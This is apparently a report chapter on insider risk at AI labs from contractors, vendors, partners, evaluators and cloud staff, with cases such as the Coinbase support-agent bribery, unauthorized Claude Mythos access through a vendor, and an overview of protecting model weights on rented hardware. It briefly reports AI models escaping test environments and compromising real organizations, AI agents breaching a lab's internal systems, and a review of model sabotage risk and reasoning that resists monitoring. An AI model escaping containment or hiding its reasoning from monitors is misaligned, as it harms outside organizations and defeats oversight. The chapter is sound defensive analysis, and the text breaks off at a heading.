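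### Later assessments and the need for a yes or no

Later researchers have found the approach more useful for analysis than as a definition. In *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020), a survey of software that detects database misuse, Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan judge that it could support finer-grained security measures. But they object that the model "does not define what is meant by an insider", and adopt the Dagstuhl workshop's yes-or-no definition instead. They discuss only the short 2008 paper by Bishop and Gates. The 2010 chapter does define an insider, but too broadly to have been of much use to them. These ideas are also difficult to test because little public data exists on insider cases, as Crampton and Huth point out in *Detecting and Countering Insider Threats*. Bishop's group itself wrote in 2010 that it "remains to be seen" whether dropping the label had simplified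 the analysis.

The group allows anyone who prefers the words "insider" and "outsider" to draw a line across the ranking, and expects the line to vary with circumstances. Courts and parties to contracts need such a line, because a judge has to decide whether someone had authorization, and a lab's agreement with its cloud host has to specify which of the host's staff will undergo background checks. The lab could require checks for everyone who scores at least 40 for theft of the weights, which would include the technician but not the tester or the evaluator. If it set the threshold at 50, the technician would not be checked, despite working in the same room with the same drives.

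## Contractors and outsourced staff

US regulators use different tests to decide whether contractors in hospitals and nuclear power plants count as insiders. Under the health privacy rule, the answer depends on who directs their work, while under the nuclear rule it depends on where they can go and what they can operate. A contractor doing the same job can therefore be an insider under one rule and an outsider under the other.

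### Who directs the work

The health privacy rule calls an organization's own people its "workforce". *§ 160.103 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines the term to cover employees, volunteers, trainees and anyone else whose conduct at work is "under the direct control" of the organization, "whether or not they are paid" by it. An outside person or company that handles patient records on a hospital's behalf is instead a "business associate", a term that expressly excludes the hospital's workforce.

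Suppose two clerks handle a hospital's billing and read the same records. One comes from a temp agency, works in the hospital's billing office and takes instructions from its supervisor. The other works for a billing company in another city, under that company's managers. The agency clerk belongs to the hospital's workforce, even though the agency pays the wages. The other clerk belongs to the workforce of the billing company, which is the hospital's business associate. When the agency clerk opens a record, the hospital is "using" it. When the hospital sends the same record to the billing company, the hospital is "disclosing" it, because the rule uses that word only for information that leaves the organization.

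Under this test, the vendor's tester belongs to the imaginary lab's workforce because the lab sets the tasks. The outsourced data worker is harder to classify. If the contracting firm assigns the work and checks the answers, the worker belongs to the firm's workforce. If the lab's own staff correct individual answers and assign tasks to each worker, the lab may have direct control. Two people grading identical answers could be classified differently because their firms organize supervision differently.

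The test is good at identifying who can train a person, correct them and take them off a task, but it is a poor guide to how much harm that person could do. For example, under this test a volunteer who brings flowers to the wards is part of the hospital's workforce, but the billing company's clerk, who can read thousands of records, is not.

### Who can enter alone

The nuclear rule, in eCFR's *§ 73.56 Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, applies regardless of employer. It covers anyone the plant's operator intends to let into protected areas without an escort, and anyone whose duties allow them to take electronic actions, on site or remotely, that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. A contractor's welder and a software engineer who logs in from another state both need clearance, but a visitor who stays with an escort generally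 does not.

Screeners verify the person's identity, question past employers, review criminal and credit history, and speak to people outside the person's family and household. A psychologist or psychiatrist also assesses the person. Once the person is inside, a program requires colleagues to report worrying behavior, and a supervisor reviews the person every year.

A contractor may run much of this screening, but only the plant's operator may grant unescorted access, and the operator remains responsible for withdrawing it. For the most sensitive areas, a manager must approve the list of people with access at least every 31 days, so a contractor whose job has finished should soon be removed. Operators also tell each other whom they have refused, and anyone turned away by one plant cannot enter another, even with an escort, without going through the full initial process.

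An AI lab could hardly do all this for every person who grades sample answers, but it could for the few outside workers who can read the weights or change the systems that protect them. Under that approach, the data worker would count as an outsider unless the lab decided that bad training answers could do comparable harm. The vendor's tester would need clearance only if the login gave access to something more dangerous than the model's ordinary answers.

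### CERT's study of trusted business partners

The CERT group at Carnegie Mellon examined what contractors and outsourced staff had done. In *Spotlight On*, Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010) defined a trusted business partner as any outside organization or individual contracted to perform a service that requires authorized access to the contracting organization's data, critical files or internal systems. An organization that is only another company's customer, such as a bank's client, does not have such a partnership.

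The definition covers two kinds of relationship. In an individual relationship, a consultant, temporary worker or contracted employee works for the organization personally. In an organizational relationship, an outside company's staff run a whole service, such as a help desk. Of the more than 300 insider cases in CERT's database, 45 involved trusted business partners (34 individual and 11 organizational), and the crimes differed a great deal.

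| | Outsourced company's staff (11 cases) | Individual contractors, consultants and temps (34 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Held a technical job | 27% | 79% |
| Used authorized access | 100% | 38% |
| Fraud | 82% | 12% |
| Theft of intellectual property | 18% | 24% |
| Sabotage | 0% | 65% |
| Motivated by financial gain | 73% | 12% |
| Motivated by revenge | 0% | 53% |

The typical outsourced insider was a clerk who used the access the job required to steal money. In one scenario based on such cases, a company gave a claims-processing firm ten accounts on its network. A poorly paid processor noticed that claims marked urgent needed no approval. Working with her boyfriend and his friends, she filed more than sixty false urgent claims, at a cost of over $75,000, before a manager at the victim company spotted the pattern in a routine audit.

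The typical individual contractor was a technician with a grievance, often about not getting a permanent job. Most used access they weren't supposed to have, such as an account that should have been closed, a hidden account they had set up or a colleague's login. One contractor, dismissed for poor performance, got back into a telecommunications company's systems with his work laptop and a shared password that nobody had changed. Revenge may have been more common than the table shows, because according to the study's text it played a significant role in 66% of individual cases.

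Weiland and colleagues compared their counts with a survey in which executives named contractors and temporary staff as the greatest internal risk. Contractors and temps made up only about 10% of CERT's cases, so employees were more often the culprits. That doesn't show that a contractor is less dangerous than an employee, because Weiland and colleagues don't report what share of the people with access were contractors. Because the figures are old and eleven cases are very few, the cases are better evidence of how these crimes happen than of how often they happen today.

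CERT's advice follows from the cases. An organization should:

- check that a partner's background checks, physical security and dismissal procedures are at least as good as its own;
- find out whether the partner has passed the work to a subcontractor or to temps;
- log who receives its data;
- keep the second approval even for urgent work;
- avoid raising false hopes of a permanent job, and remove a contractor's access when telling them they won't get one;
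- write its security rules into the contract, require partners to impose them on subcontractors, and require notice when key staff leave.

### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, suffered a much larger version of the outsourced clerk's crime. TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company, had supplied it with customer service staff since 2017, according to *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). Some worked in Indore, India, and a person familiar with their wages said TaskUs paid them $500 to $700 a month.

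Criminals paid support agents to copy Coinbase customers' records, then posed as Coinbase employees and used the records to persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. The stolen data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords or private keys. On May 11, 2025, someone emailed Coinbase demanding $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase (2025) disclosed the demand four days later in a filing with the US securities regulator. The company refused to pay and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

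The breach affected 69,461 people, according to the notice in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025). Coinbase first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. In 2025 it paid $311.2 million in cash to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs, according to the annual filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

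Coinbase's documents use several names for the agents. The securities filing calls them "contractors or employees", and the letter to customers, *Notice of Data Breach*, calls them "individuals performing services for Coinbase". The public announcement, *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), calls them "insiders", and the Maine notice lists the breach as "Insider wrongdoing". The insider label is right under an access-based definition, because the agents needed the records to do their jobs. Under the direct-control test, agents who took their daily instructions from TaskUs managers would belong to TaskUs's workforce.

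The two companies' accounts differ in part. Coinbase told the regulator that its own monitoring had detected agents opening records without a business need, and that it had immediately fired them. TaskUs says it found two employees stealing data, reported them to Coinbase at once and fired them. Both accounts could be true, since a person familiar with the incident told Weiss and Roberts that the criminals had also targeted other outsourcing companies, in some cases successfully.

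Customers suing TaskUs allege a wider conspiracy. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), they allege that the thefts began in September 2024, about three months before the date in the Maine notice. They also allege that agents received $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, that one agent took as many as 200 photographs on some days, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs laid off 226 people in Indore in January 2025, which the customers say it did because it could not identify everyone involved. TaskUs denies the allegations and says that Coinbase employees were targeted too. These claims remain unproven. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former customer service agent had been arrested in India (*Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, Bloomberg Law,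 2025).

Coinbase's annual filing mentions internal checks on certain vendors with whom it may share data. Those checks cover companies, and TaskUs was in the best position to check individual agents because it hired them. Coinbase could see which records each agent opened in its own tools, but if the complaint is right about the photographs, only someone in the room could have seen the copying, and a supervisor involved in the scheme would not have reported it.

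Coinbase could cut off an agent's access to its tools without TaskUs's agreement, and this was probably Coinbase's most useful power. It could also drop the vendor, as it later did, but neither power helped until somebody had noticed the theft.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a vendor's environment

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to a group of large companies and about 40 other organizations to help them secure their own systems. On April 21 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

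In its first public statement, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The company said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. A week after Bloomberg's report, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the access had been revoked and the company had no other concerns about access control.

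The remaining details come from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg reported that one forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly found the new model using that member's credentials and information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The source said the group had not used the model for hacking and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

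News outlets describe the forum member's job differently. The Next Web (2026), in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, says the person was employed at a contractor, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, calls the person a third-party contractor. In CERT's terms, the first is an organizational relationship and the second an individual one, which affects who had the power to vet and dismiss this person.

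If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's employee was an insider for whatever Anthropic had permitted them to evaluate. It is unclear whether that included Mythos. The other members of the group reached the same model, but they were outsiders under any definition of "insider" that requires permission. An incident report that used only one of these labels would be incomplete.

The public accounts do not identify who vetted the contractor's employee. Monitoring also seems to have been weak somewhere. The group reportedly kept using the model for two weeks if the release was on April 7, as The Next Web reported, or for one week if it was on April 14, the date in the California bulletin. Bloomberg's source said the group avoided offensive tasks so as not to attract attention. Someone revoked the access within a week of the report, but the bulletin does not specify whether it was Anthropic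 or the vendor.

Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but each partner or contractor then decides which of its own people get a login. A lab that approves forty organizations has therefore not approved each person who gets access through them. David Lindner, security chief at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the companies involved had probably had access.

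### What subcontracting takes away

When a lab employs a tester directly, it can check the tester's past, monitor their use of the model, close their account and dismiss them. Suppose the lab instead hires a staffing vendor, which is short of people and takes the tester from a smaller agency. Any background check is now left to the agency. If the agency dismisses the tester, it has to tell the vendor, which has to tell the lab, and the tester's login works until the lab finds out and closes the account. The lab has no contract with the agency and may never have heard of it, but would still bear most of the damage if its unreleased model leaked.

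In one of CERT's cases, a telecommunications company gave documents to its outside law firm, which subcontracted work to a document-imaging company. An employee there had his nephew, a student, helping out unofficially, and the nephew stole trade secrets and posted them online. The telecommunications company could hardly have vetted him, since even the imaging company had no official record of him.

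Under the HIPAA privacy rule, a subcontractor that handles patient records for a business associate is itself a business associate, however many contracts separate it from the hospital. This gives the subcontractor legal duties, but it does not let the hospital see what the subcontractor's staff are doing.

The nuclear rule goes further by requiring the plant's operator to have a contractual right to audit the screening done by contractors and their subcontractors at any time, including without notice, and to take away copies of documents. The operator must also audit, about once a year, any screening services provided by off-site contractor or subcontractor staff. A frontier lab could ask for similar rights, at least from the few vendors whose staff can reach its most valuable systems, though a large supplier might refuse.

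A lab can keep the power to revoke access more easily than the power to vet. If each outside worker has a personal account on the lab's own systems, the lab can close it in minutes. Revoking access is harder when the vendor runs the environment or several workers share an account. In CERT's claims scenario, the victim company could see that one of the partner's ten accounts showed unusual activity, but it had to trace that activity to a person.

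An indemnification clause in the contract can also move some of the loss back to the vendor. Coinbase's first estimate of its costs left out possible indemnification claims and other recoveries. Such a clause gives the vendor a reason to be careful, provided it has enough money to pay. Compensation is a poor remedy for a lab whose weights have leaked, though, because it can't retrieve the copies.

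### The risk of becoming an employer

Companies have a legal reason to treat contractors differently from their own staff. In the United States, if a company controls how someone works, courts and government agencies may decide that it is that person's employer, alone or jointly with the staffing agency that pays them. The company may then owe wages, benefits or taxes it had not planned for. A lab that vets, trains and disciplines contractors exactly like its own staff may be creating evidence that it is their employer.

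This objection is especially strong against the direct-control test, because the test depends on much the same facts. If a lab states in its security policy that it directs the tester's daily work, the tester's lawyer can quote that statement. The health privacy rule counts people as workforce even if the organization doesn't pay them, but that definition is for privacy purposes and doesn't determine who employs them.

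The objection is much weaker against checks that depend on access. A nuclear operator has to screen anyone who will walk around the plant alone, including a contractor's welder. A lab can likewise require background checks, personal accounts and logging for everyone with access to a given system, and leave pay, hours and promotion to the vendor. This lowers the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because the tests for employment vary between laws and countries and usually cover the whole relationship.

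Dismissal is the most delicate point. Coinbase says in its letter to customers that "we fired the individuals involved", although TaskUs says it dismissed the two employees it had caught. A lab that suspects a vendor's tester can withdraw the login, which ends access as quickly as firing the tester would, then tell the vendor why and let the vendor decide what happens to the tester's job.

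## Partner organizations and outside evaluators

A partner organization is a separate organization that gets access to a lab's systems, data or models under an agreement but keeps its own management and interests. Examples include a data firm that serves several competing labs, the company that makes the lab's chips, and an institute that tests its models. The lab has less say over a partner's staff than over a vendor's tester, whose daily work it can assign even when it cannot dismiss the tester. The lab negotiates the agreement and can close the partner's accounts, but the partner chooses who uses them. The partner's owners can also sell the organization, even to one of the lab's rivals.

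### Why breach statistics put partners in their own class

The VERIS incident vocabulary puts partners in their own class, between insiders and outsiders. VERIS's *Threat Actors* defines internal actors as an organization's own people, including independent contractors and interns. The organization trusts them and gives them some privileges. External actors usually have no trust or privileges. Partners are third parties in a business relationship with the organization, such as suppliers, hosting providers and outsourced IT support, and they usually have some trust and some privileges.

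Under these classes, a bribed TaskUs agent would be a partner actor, but a consultant Coinbase had hired as an individual would be an internal one. This matches CERT's division between organizational and individual relationships. The tester from the imaginary lab's vendor is harder to classify, because the tester works like an independent contractor but is on the vendor's payroll.

A partner can also appear in a VERIS record as the route of an attack rather than the culprit. VERIS codes the route separately, and one option is "partner connection or credential". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that matches VERIS codes to known attack techniques, matches this code to the abuse of a trusted relationship. If a gang breaks into a lab with a password stolen from a supplier, the culprit is external and the supplier is only the route, but if the supplier's own technician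 uses the same password to steal, the culprit is a partner.

This distinction affects how to read the best-known figure on the subject, which comes from the annual Data Breach Investigations Report by Verizon (2026), the telecommunications company. In the latest edition, published in May, 48% of the breaches involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The 60% in the headline is the growth in that share. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reported that the share had already doubled from 15% to 30% in the previous edition. According to Tech.co's *Verizon Study* (2025), which describes the 2025 edition, third parties include suppliers, vendors, hosting partners and IT support providers.

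The 48% covers all breaches in which a third party was involved, whoever carried them out, so it is not a count of malicious partner staff. The standard examples have an outside attacker. Expert Insights reports that Verizon's textbook case is Salesloft Drift, a chat tool. Hackers stole login tokens from it in 2025 and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* also explains the risk through compromised vendor accounts, and recommends stronger logins, removing inactive accounts and putting security requirements in vendor contracts. Verizon has had a different category for people who abuse their position. Verizon's *Data Breach Digest*, an older publication, calls it "insider and privilege misuse" and applies it to any trusted actor, so a bribed support agent could belong both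 there and in the third-party total.

The figure is a good reason for a lab to check how its partners' accounts and software connect to its systems, but it is little help in deciding how many of a partner's employees need background checks. The data are also from 2025, before the cases involving Anthropic's vendors.

### A way in through a vendor's software

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked in Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages.

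Anthropic said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the vendor's. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post. According to Anthropic, the systems held some business contacts and basic user account records, but the researchers did not reach code, model weights or customers' exchanges with its models. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

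Nobody at the software vendor seems to have acted in bad faith. Background checks on all its programmers would not have found the flaws. No insider definition based on people describes what went wrong, because the authorized access belonged to software that Anthropic had connected to its systems for ordinary office work. A compromised supplier was also behind the Mythos case, and Tom's Hardware traces that supplier's breach to a breach at one of its own suppliers.

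Anthropic switched the product off, which did not require the vendor's consent, but it could not repair it, so it waited for the vendor to confirm a fix before turning it back on. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. He said that connected outside applications are a hard problem for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

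Cathedral's researchers worked under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for flaws under set rules, so they had at least some permission. Anthropic says they broke some of the rules, did not disclose everything they had done and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the minimum. Under NIST's definition, whether the researchers were briefly insiders would depend on whether they followed the program's rules.

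### A data supplier with a new part-owner

Scale AI prepares and labels the data that AI companies use in training. In June 2025 Meta finalized a deal to pay about $15 billion for 49% of the company, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's other customers included Google and OpenAI, both Meta competitors.

Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, which should limit Meta's influence over how Scale handles other customers' data. But Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta and kept his seat on Scale's board. Fortune (2025) reported that he also told employees he would take a few of them with him.

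Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent $150 million there in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had set aside $200 million for 2025. After the deal, Google planned to end the relationship and began talks with Scale's competitors, according to Reuters reporting cited by Verdict. Fortune reported that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back.

OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that the sale drove customers away. Its finance chief first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Days later the company confirmed that it was phasing out the work, but said it had started doing so before the deal (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

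A customer could want to leave Scale without suspecting anyone there. Suppose a rival buys half of the contracting firm that employs the imaginary lab's data worker. The worker still has the same tasks, pay and supervisor, and may not have heard about the sale. But tasks that hint at the purpose of the lab's next model are now useful to the rival, and the worker might be grading answers for that rival by the autumn.

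NIST's and CISA's definitions of an insider don't depend on who owns a person's employer, so the workers still count as insiders after the sale, even though the risk has changed. If the lab then cancels the contract, thousands of workers lose their access because of a transaction that none of them chose. By contrast, an employee's status usually ends through an event that involves the employee, such as a resignation or dismissal.

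A lab can prepare for this in the agreement by requiring notice before a sale and reserving the right to end access at once and have its data deleted if a competitor buys a stake. But deletion is difficult to verify, and the lab may not be able to leave quickly. A lab that needs $200 million worth of labeled data a year has to find another supplier, and the old supplier's staff may still be working with its data during the changeover.

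### A former colleague at the supplier

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, and Tokyo Electron supplies some of its machines. Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC before moving to a marketing job at Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. According to the court's account, as reported by WOKV, he used his relationships with former TSMC colleagues to collect trade secrets about the company's 2-nanometer process, its most advanced way of making chips. He photographed and copied materials and passed them on to improve Tokyo Electron's bids.

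Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Tokyo Electron had fired an employee over the case and was cooperating with investigators. On April 27, 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison. It also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, and the ruling was open to appeal (Taipei Times, 2026). *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that the fine was for failures of supervision and that the court also convicted several other engineers and a second Tokyo Electron employee.

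Tokyo Electron says that no confidential data leaked and that it is in discussions about the case (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*). Its denial of a leak is hard to reconcile with the court's findings, unless the company means that the material went no further than its own staff.

Whether Chen Li-ming counts as an insider depends on the definition. CISA and CERT would count him as a TSMC insider, but NIST would not, because his authorized access had ended. In VERIS he is a partner actor, since he worked for a supplier. The engineers who helped him still worked at TSMC, so they were insiders on any definition, and he could reach the files only through them. Bishop and colleagues' ranking method suits this case because it adds anyone who can reach an asset through a person already on the list.

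A supplier in this position is less reliable than an outsourcing company at preventing its staff from misusing a customer's information. TaskUs lost a large customer when its agents sold Coinbase's records, so it had a strong reason to stop them. Tokyo Electron stood to win orders from the information Chen brought in. It could benefit without having asked him to do it, and the judge said his main motive was to improve his own performance at work. But a manager who sees a salesperson's bids improve may not ask why. A fine for poor supervision gives the employer a reason to ask, though this one was suspended and is small for one of the world's biggest suppliers of chipmaking tools.

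This kind of theft is also hard to distinguish from legitimate cooperation. A supplier has to know something about its customer's plans to build machines that suit them, so questions about the next process are a normal part of the job. The imaginary lab has the same difficulty with its chip maker's support engineer, who cannot fix a fault without asking how the lab uses the processors. If the engineer used to work at the lab, old friends there may answer questions that they would refuse from a stranger. The lab could ask partners to disclose when they assign one of its former employees to its account, and it could route technical questions through a logged channel, but neither measure would stop friends from talking privately.

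### What outside evaluators get to see

An outside safety evaluator needs deep access to find anything the lab has missed. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had considerable access when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR received unredacted copies of the report and of a draft review by one of Anthropic's teams. Anthropic also answered METR's questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR says that in one case its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

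METR then tried a similar exercise with four competing companies at once. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working out an answer, and AI companies often hide the raw version from customers.

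The terms were meant to protect both the companies' secrets and METR's independence. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could decide what nonpublic evidence METR published but had no editorial control over the conclusions. A company could still weaken a criticism by withholding the evidence for it. METR partly addresses this by stating that the public report notes every redaction important to its conclusions, but readers have to trust METR on this.

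Like Scale, METR knew things about several competing companies at the same time. None of them can buy shares in METR, because it is a nonprofit, but its researchers can still change jobs. Evaluators also keep what they learn after a review ends. METR (2026) used some nonpublic information from an earlier review to assess Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. This probably improved the assessment.

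A lab can reasonably apply the usual insider controls to outside evaluators, such as giving each one a personal account and logging every query. But the team that built the model could learn from the logs which weaknesses an evaluator was looking for, then fix those and leave the rest. A lab could reduce this temptation by letting only its security staff read the logs until the evaluator has finished.

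Evaluators can also cause harm unintentionally. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had left test environments and compromised real organizations. It said the root cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for it, according to The Record. The misunderstanding had left the test machines open to the internet, although the models had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. Neither company knew about the faulty setup until additional monitoring revealed it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Vetting Irregular's staff would not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic said the machines were separate from its internal systems and customer data, so the damage fell on other organizations, which had no agreement with either company.

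### Government evaluators inside the company

The US government's testing of frontier models has been largely voluntary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the government's voluntary testing ground. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review. A lab that agrees to such a review chooses to give the reviewers access to its model.

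The SAFE AI Act would change that. Its three House sponsors released an outline on November 19, 2026, and one of them, Celeste Maloy, said that it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on December 2 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has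 given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

The table shows how an embedded evaluator would differ from other people with access to the imaginary lab. The last row is an inference from the draft's general design.

| Person | Who chooses the person? | Who can end the access? | What could end it without any act by the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff engineer | The lab | The lab | A layoff or a change of duties |
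| Outsourced data worker | The contracting firm | The lab or the firm | A competitor buys the firm |
| Chip maker's support engineer | The chip maker | The lab or the chip maker | The fault is fixed, or the lab changes supplier |
| Independent evaluator | The evaluator's organization | The lab or that organization | The agreement expires |
| Embedded government evaluator | The government | Probably the government | A new law or a reassignment |

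With every other partner, the lab doesn't choose the person but can still cut off access. It probably couldn't cut off an embedded evaluator, since a lab that could lock the evaluator out at will could also avoid an unwelcome test. Definitions based on authorized access assume that the organization grants the access, but here a statute would grant it whether or not the lab agreed. NIST's wording does not specify who must authorize access, so it could still cover the evaluator.

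Resident evaluators have a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants. They work alongside the operator's staff but don't take direction from it. An AI lab with resident evaluators would need a similar arrangement, in which the government vets its own people and the lab can log what they do and report concerns to their agency. The lab would also have to decide in advance what happens if it suspects an evaluator of copying the weights. Because the draft calls for tests before a model's first internal use, evaluators might get access to the model before most of the lab's employees do.

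## Cloud and hardware providers' staff

A cloud company's staff don't need an account with the lab to reach its model, because the weights sit on machines that the company owns and its staff repair and configure. Outside evaluators, by contrast, use an account that the lab can log and close. How much access the cloud staff have depends on where the weights are at a given moment and who controls the decryption key.

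### Where the weights sit

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design paper about running a finished model on someone else's hardware without letting the hardware's owner read it. Pattern Labs now calls itself Irregular, and is the evaluation company involved in Anthropic's July 2026 incidents. On rented machines, the weights pass through several places:

1. **Storage.** An encrypted copy waits on the provider's drives. A thief who takes it cannot use it without the key, but can keep it in the hope of decrypting it later.
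2. **The network.** When a server loads the model, the encrypted copy travels to it over the provider's network. The key comes separately, usually from a key management system.
3. **The server's main memory.** Software on the server decrypts the weights. On an ordinary rented machine, they are now in memory in readable form.
4. **The accelerators.** The server passes the weights to the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. A large model needs many of these chips, so data also crosses the links between them.

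A lab cannot yet keep a model's weights encrypted while the model is running. The chips need the unencrypted weights to do the arithmetic, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not ready for models of this size. So while a model is answering questions, a readable copy of its weights exists inside a building the lab doesn't own.

### Who comes near them

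The imaginary lab's technician handles only encrypted files when removing a failed drive. A running server holds a readable copy, and the technician has physical access to the server but no login to open the files.

System administrators can gain much more access without entering the building. They manage the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. On a conventional cloud server, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a customer's memory (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). Administrators also use the control plane, a set of tools for shutting down, duplicating and reconfiguring customers' machines.

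Executives may have no login or badge for the data center, but they can tell an administrator what to do and decide how the company responds to a government's demand for data. Requiring two administrators to approve every change would stop one dishonest administrator, but not a manager who gives both of them the same instruction.

None of these people has the lab's permission to read the weights. The table compares each person's work with what they could reach on an ordinary rented server.

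| Role | Permitted work | Practical access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center technician | Handle drives and servers | Encrypted files, and the hardware that holds the readable copy |
| System administrator | Manage the hypervisor and control plane | The readable copy in memory |
| Firmware engineer | Write the code that runs beneath the operating system | The readable copy, if harmful code gets past review |
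| Support engineer | Read diagnostic files | Whatever the files contain, which could include pieces of the weights |
| Executive | Direct the staff | Whatever the staff can reach |

### Keys that the customer holds

The most familiar control is encryption with a key that the customer holds. How much this keeps from the provider depends on where the key is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

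- **The provider's own key service, under the lab's account.** This is the most convenient choice, but the provider's staff can physically reach the machines that run the service. Anyone who takes over the lab's administrator account could also get the key's use with a simple policy edit.
- **A machine that the lab owns.** The provider can no longer change the policy. The lab has to build a secure key system itself and connect it to the provider over an outside network.
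- **Inside the protected part of the server that runs the model.** The key never leaves, but the engineering is difficult. According to the paper, RAND's two highest security levels for model weights in effect require this option.

Any of these makes a stolen drive much less useful. But the lab has to release the key whenever it runs the model, and an administrator can then read the decrypted weights from an ordinary server's memory.

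### Hosts without an operator login

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tries to remove its own administrators' access to customers' workloads altogether. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, moves much of the work of running customers' machines onto dedicated hardware. According to AWS, even the most privileged operators can use only logged administrative tools that cannot reach those workloads.

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to examine these claims. AWS's claims include that its employees cannot log in to the underlying host and that no administrative tool can read customer content there. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as a review of the system's architecture. NCC found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims.

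This is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about any particular server today, because a design review cannot establish that every machine was built and maintained to the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders generally find such controls hard to verify. They add that AWS includes the promise in its service terms, which gives customers a contract term to enforce if the promise is false.

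Some support work still requires a person to look inside a customer's system. A provider can require the customer to approve each request first, which gives the lab a chance to refuse and a record of who asked. The lab still has to judge whether the request is reasonable, and approving a repair doesn't by itself let the lab monitor the work. Cloud companies use the word "lockbox" for such procedures, but it doesn't always mean that the customer decides. Microsoft told the news organization ProPublica about an internal "Lockbox" process in which one of its own US employees reviews the request.

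### Chips that keep the host out

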